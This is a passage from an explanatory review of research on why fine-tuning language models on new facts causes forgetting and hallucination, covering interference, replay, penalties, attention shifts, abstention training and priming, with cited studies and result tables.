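| From both halves | Declines slowly and steadily | Declines slowly and steadily |

In the first case, the model shifted all its predictions towards B's half. When the researchers subtracted the average change in scores across A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

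This mechanism doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. The new people's cities and employers came from the same lists as the old people's, which should have produced a slow decline by Palit and colleagues' account. Interference between individual names may have been stronger, because there were up to 16,000 new people instead of 500. By a rough count, Zucchet and colleagues' model was also fuller, with about 12 parameters per bit of stored information compared with about 50 in the other transformer, so its old facts may have had smaller margins.

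### Hidden facts and lost facts

Group A's recovery without replay shows that the model hadn't erased those facts. Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalization. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. The shift then changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

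γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts, and γ_ind measures how much the individual parts do. The shift then grows and shrinks as follows:

1. At first γ_sh is positive, because moving towards B's half improves the predictions. The shift begins to grow.
2. γ_ind is negative, because the individual parts point to wrong answers. Normalization fixes the total length, so a larger shift shrinks these parts, which lowers the loss. The shift keeps growing.
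3. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and γ_ind turns positive. The shift now gets in the way, so training reverses it, and the old facts become readable again.

Without normalization, recall of the old facts in the toy memory collapsed and never recovered. The timing in the transformer also fits this explanation. When Palit and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size, the number of training steps before accuracy on the old facts reached its lowest point varied by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same. Higher learning rates made accuracy on the old facts fall further.

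An earlier experiment suggested that much of the loss is temporary. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At many points during this training, the researchers copied the model, briefly retrained the copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copy made after 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the one made at the end scored 96%.

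The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. Zucchet and colleagues describe the early damage as the erasure of knowledge, but they measured only loss and accuracy, which can't distinguish a lost fact from one the model still stores but can't recall. They also noticed that performance on people learned before fine-tuning sometimes improved again without replay. Running the same retraining test on their models would show how much knowledge was lost.

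### Penalties slow forgetting, replay changes where it ends

A common remedy is to penalize changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this term to the loss:

$$\frac k2\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where θ_i is a weight, ω_i is its estimated importance to the old data, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues analyse this in a single-layer transformer whose value matrix stores how strongly each token supports each answer. Training on new data alone pulls these weights towards the answer frequencies in the new data, wherever they started. The theory predicts that the penalty slows this movement but hardly changes where it ends.

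The second part of that claim depends on the importance values. Take a single weight with a quadratic loss around its new best value. With the penalty, it settles at

$$\frac{\theta^{\text{new}}+k\omega\,\theta^{\text{old}}}{1+k\omega}$$

If kω is 1, the weight stops halfway to its new value, so a penalty can change where it ends up, but if kω is 0.01, the weight still goes 99% of the way. Wang and colleagues argue that old knowledge about a token survives only if all of that token's association weights are important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts.

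Their results with Pythia fit this. They stopped each run once the model's first-token accuracy on the new people had passed about 90%:

| Penalty strength k | Old people, first token | New people, first token | New people, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 94.3% | 68.5% |
| 10⁶ | 9.0% | 93.2% | 39.5% |
| 10⁷ | 9.1% | 92.7% | 9.7% |
| 10⁸ | 8.7% | 93.2% | 11.8% |

The penalty preserved none of the old knowledge and made the new knowledge less complete. Kaplan and colleagues' derivation suggests another reason why it didn't protect old facts. A penalty on weight changes limits the size of each update, but the damage depends on which old subjects overlap with the new one, which can't be determined from the update's size.

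Replay changes the frequencies. If a tenth of the training data describes old people, the weights for a token such as "James" settle at a mixture of old and new answers instead of the new ones alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they had trained on the same biographies. Without replay, its first-token accuracy on old people was 25%. Replaying one real biography of each old person kept it at 94%, even when replay made up 10% of the data.

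When they instead replayed two biographies for half of the old people and none for the rest, accuracy was 83%. Even if the model made no mistakes about the first half, it must have answered at least about 65% of the questions about the other half correctly. Replay therefore also protects facts about people who aren't replayed, as expected if part of the damage is common to all old facts. These are accuracies at the end of training, so they don't conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that replay fails to prevent the early drop.

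### Choosing what to replay

Developers often can't replay the original data because they don't have it. An alternative is to have the old model generate some. Wang and colleagues' method, STOC, chooses the prompts from the new training text:

1. Run the model on a new biography and average the attention each token receives over all layers and heads.
2. Slide a fixed-length window over the text and select snippets that receive a lot of attention.
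3. Give these snippets to the old model as prompts and let it continue them.
4. Remove near-duplicates and mix the results with the new biographies.

Since attention favours informative tokens in their theory, a selected snippet might be part of a name. It should prompt the old model to write about people who share it, whose facts are the ones most at risk. The researchers compared STOC with random snippets and with LAMOL, an older method that prompts the model with special tokens. The table gives first-token accuracy on old people when replay makes up 20% of the data:

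| Replay data | Pythia | Pythia, first six layers frozen | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 16.6% | 21.0% | – |
| LAMOL | 20.5% | 22.8% | 65.8% |
| STOC | 49.8% | 55.7% | 68.3% |
| Real biographies of every old person | – | – | 94.9% |

Accuracy on new people was about 94% to 96% throughout. STOC made a large difference in Pythia but a small one in Qwen, where even the best generated data fell well short of real biographies.

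Generated replay can do better in other settings. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Keeping the model's predictions on text it had generated itself close to those it made before fine-tuning nearly eliminated forgetting, unless the model was almost full and could learn new material only by overwriting old material. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but required many more steps, while replay allowed fast training with little forgetting.

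### What the toy accounts leave out

The facts in all these toy memories are independent. Learning where one person lives has no bearing on where anyone else lives, so any change to an old answer is an error. But real facts are often related. If a company moves to another city, a model should change its answers about where the employees work, and the same overlap that damages old answers in these experiments could help it do so. The experiments also don't cover new facts that contradict old ones.

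The derivations also treat the subjects' vectors as given. Kaplan and colleagues hold them fixed during fine-tuning, and Palit and colleagues choose how much they overlap. In a pretrained model, the overlap comes from training on text about real people and places, and further training can change it. An invented name made from familiar pieces may start with a vector close to those of thousands of real names, while a random identifier's vector may have few neighbours.

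Wang and colleagues' theory also covers only a single layer, and they acknowledge that it can't explain why freezing a model's bottom layers helps. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing these layers in their model raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while none of the other methods they tried without old data exceeded 22%.

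## Does fine-tuning on new facts make pretrained models hallucinate?

Fine-tuning on new facts makes a pretrained model hallucinate if training continues until the model has memorized them. The model then gives wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, and the best-supported explanation is interference between stored facts. Fine-tuning can also train a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Interference can't explain these guesses, because the model never stored the facts in question.

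### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers who invent biographies can control what a model has seen, but with a model pretrained on real text, they first have to find out what it knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what Google's PaLM 2-S knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

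| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, accuracy barely changed if the unknown facts were removed from the data. After 50 passes the model had learned all the facts, and the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy on the other questions.

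The slow learning of new facts is weaker evidence for the toy theory than it seems. For a known fact, the model only has to learn to give an answer it already has, so comparing new facts with known ones doesn't show that new facts need more repetitions in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

The damage was close to linear. If k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set, then accuracy in per cent was about

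$$36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy on such a dataset did fall by that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on seven relations that weren't in the training data, though by less than half as much. Learning where unfamiliar places are located can thus make a model worse at answering who founded a company.

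When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell even on highly known test questions, from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

Other studies found similar effects in other models. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B did best after training on known facts and worst after training on unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

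### Names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues then tested three possible causes: a shortage of storage, a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, and interference between similar subjects. They taught the model which country each invented place belongs to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

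With 10,000 places, they also tried mixtures of the two. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for the new places were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction:

| New places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
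| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference. A million identifiers should take about as much storage as a million names, and they give the model as much practice answering questions about unknown places. A habit of guessing could still contribute if it spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training questions.

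The linear memory predicts the order in the table but not the amounts of forgetting. In its formula, forgetting depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with an old one. That product is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and roughly 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Much of the measured similarity may come from features that all place vectors share and that recall doesn't use. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula only as a qualitative guide.

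The remedies tested also fit the memory account. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. When only the feed-forward layers were trained, it learned 94% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on old facts fell to 78%.

Self-distillation reduced this damage by penalizing the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The drop on old facts shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Penalties on weight changes barely helped. On ordinary instruction data, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

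### When attention moves away from the subject

Fine-tuning can also make a model ignore facts that are still in its weights. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed this in a one-layer transformer with orthogonal embeddings, like those in the toy models. They define the salience of a fact as the score that the value matrix W_V gives the right answer a from the subject s alone:

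$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

Here φ gives a token's embedding and r is the relation. Salience grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining. Recall fails once the subject's share of attention falls below a constant divided by the salience. If the constant is 0.4, recall fails below 10% for a fact with salience 4 and below 40% for a fact with salience 1.

Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. For a little-known actor, that may be the word "occupation" rather than the name, because "actor" is a common occupation. All questions about occupations share that word, so the shift reduces attention to every name. The model then gives plausible generic answers, much as it does in the relation-only stage, even though it still stores the facts.

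Ghosal and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with two training sets. Both covered the same relations and answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), but one was about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the model scored 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. It also attended less to the subject after training on the obscure set. On history questions, the model scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the data and 58.8% after training on all of it.

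In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same shift with entirely new facts. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every training fact about one attribute, such as university, was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Attention to people's names also fell. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage, which suggests that the shift helps cause the loss of accuracy.

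The remedy was to put known facts at the end of training. When these facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. Accuracy also recovered on attributes missing from the final batch, so the remedy does more than refresh individual facts.

These results seem to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns barely change during fine-tuning, and with the small losses Kaplan and colleagues found when they trained only attention. The training data may explain part of the difference. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' facts were well known, and in Ghosal and colleagues' theory such facts push attention back towards the subject. Zucchet and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile because they trained on whole biographies rather than questions and used no known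 facts in many runs.

### Learning to answer without knowing

This doesn't explain why a model invents an answer about something it never knew. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that the model copies the kind of answer it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. A model that can't answer those questions correctly can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among their answers.

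They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

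The same method can teach a model to abstain. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply mostly to unfamiliar test questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, whether the model gave that reply no longer depended on familiarity. So the model must have some internal signal of whether a question is familiar, and fine-tuning determines how that signal affects its answers.

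Rewards similarly affect whether a model guesses. With 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

Gekhman and colleagues' results also support this account. When they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer dropped late in training. It was 61.8% both at the early stopping point, when the model answered 59% of test questions, and at the end, when it answered 56%. This is expected if the model no longer had new facts to store.

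Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to real instruction data. They broke each training response into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each one, and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. If too little remained, the new response could be a refusal. They then asked the fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people:

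| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. This happened because the model learned to stop earlier, mostly on people about whom the ordinary model made things up, and not because it became better informed. Other remedies change the training objective instead of the data. *PRISM* (2026), for example, describes replacing single correct answers with softer targets.

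### How one surprising text spreads

Training on a single text can also affect a model's unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained a separate copy of a model on each. After learning a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, the model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by how many times more likely the keyword becomes in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

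The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that level. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and showing a model a text three times was enough to produce it.

The linear memory explains part of this. Raising a keyword's probability to 90% takes a score increase of 4.4 if it starts at 10%, and 13.7 if it starts at 0.001%. A related sentence with an overlap of 0.3 with the training text receives 30% of that increase, which multiplies the keyword's odds there by about 4 in the first case and 60 in the second.

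But this calculation gives a gradual increase with no threshold. It also implies priming should grow along with memorization, which Sun and colleagues saw in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama. They acknowledge the mechanism is unknown.

They found two ways to reduce priming. Rewriting the text so that intermediate explanations made the keyword less surprising cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other models. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes removed a median of 96% of the priming in PaLM 2, while the model still memorized the text. No simple memory model predicts this second result. *What happens when LLMs learn new things?*, an article by one of the researchers, reports that placing the text in the prompt also caused much less priming than training on it.

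### Varied text makes new facts easier to add

Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each new fact as a single question and answer, repeated up to 50 times. Fine-tuning adds facts much more reliably when the wording varies. Davidson and colleagues used ten paraphrases per fact to teach 150 invented facts to a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. All eight models learned new facts, though the smaller Phi-4 learned them less completely.

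The approach also works on a larger scale. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), training on varied study material generated from Wikipedia articles raised accuracy on a set of short factual questions to 66%, compared with 16% for plain fine-tuning on the articles. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports implanting facts through synthetic documents, even though the original model, when asked, rated most of those documents as highly synthetic. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), facts trained in through 10,000 documents each withstood a user's objections better than facts supplied in the prompt.

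The order of training also matters. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of teaching models facts about 10,000 invented people. One trained them on biographies first and questions afterwards, and the other mixed the two. Models stored the biographies either way, but only mixed training taught them to answer new questions well. A model can therefore store a new fact and still fail to use it.

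Despite these successes, further training can impair a model's recall of facts it learned earlier. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the 150 invented facts collapsed.

### Recognizing a fact before stating it

The models could still recognize many of those facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them open questions, such as what cures an invented disease, and yes-or-no questions about a proposed cure. All the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right answer. Their ability to judge answers also declined more slowly under further training than their ability to produce them, especially in larger models.

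An associative memory offers a simple explanation. The model states the right answer only if that answer outscores every alternative, but it can judge a proposed answer by whether that one score is high. Suppose the right answer scores 2 on average, wrong ones average 0, and all scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the model accepts any proposed answer that scores above 1, it judges correctly 84% of the time. With 10,000 possible answers, however, the right one scores highest only about 4% of the time. The tested models reasoned in words before answering, so this is an analogy and not an account of their computations.

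Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers in the training sentences. The models switched to the new answer, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. The new text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. An associative memory can behave this way if training stops once the new answer outscores the old one, because the old answer may still score higher than unrelated ones.

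They looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models were poor at both stating facts and judging whether a given answer was right for the least-documented events, better at judging than stating for events with moderate coverage, and good at both for the best-documented ones. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning didn't noticeably improve its ability to state the answer.

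The models also had trouble with music charts, which change every week. They were less likely to reject a song that had held a position in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. This resembles accepting outdated answers, but the models could also be confusing similar dates. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, which favours the second explanation.

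### Facts or co-occurring words?

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has learned the fact in a usable form. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models 40 invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten ways. The other used a detour: it gave several cities a colour each, then said that the capital of Andoria had a certain colour. Llama 3 8B scored as follows:

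| Test | Direct statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed questions | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Questions combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

When trained on direct statements, the model gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". It had learned which words appear together. Indirect references prevent this shortcut because several cities appear equally often with Andoria.

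The toy memories learn the same way as the model trained on direct statements. They add the score "France" gives to Paris to the score "capital" gives to it, and cannot reverse the result when the sentence contains "not". They can therefore explain how a model recalls an answer and how new answers disturb old ones, but not how a model uses a fact in reasoning.

The two kinds of learning took place partly in different layers of the trained models. Undoing the changes in the middle layers removed the ability to answer simple questions learned from direct statements, while multiple-choice accuracy depended on the lowest third of the layers. Zhang and colleagues used this to improve training on ordinary text. They reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their original weights and trained again on the same sentences, which raised accuracy on questions combining two facts from 38.8% to 51.2%.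 This was still far below the accuracy reached by training with indirect references.
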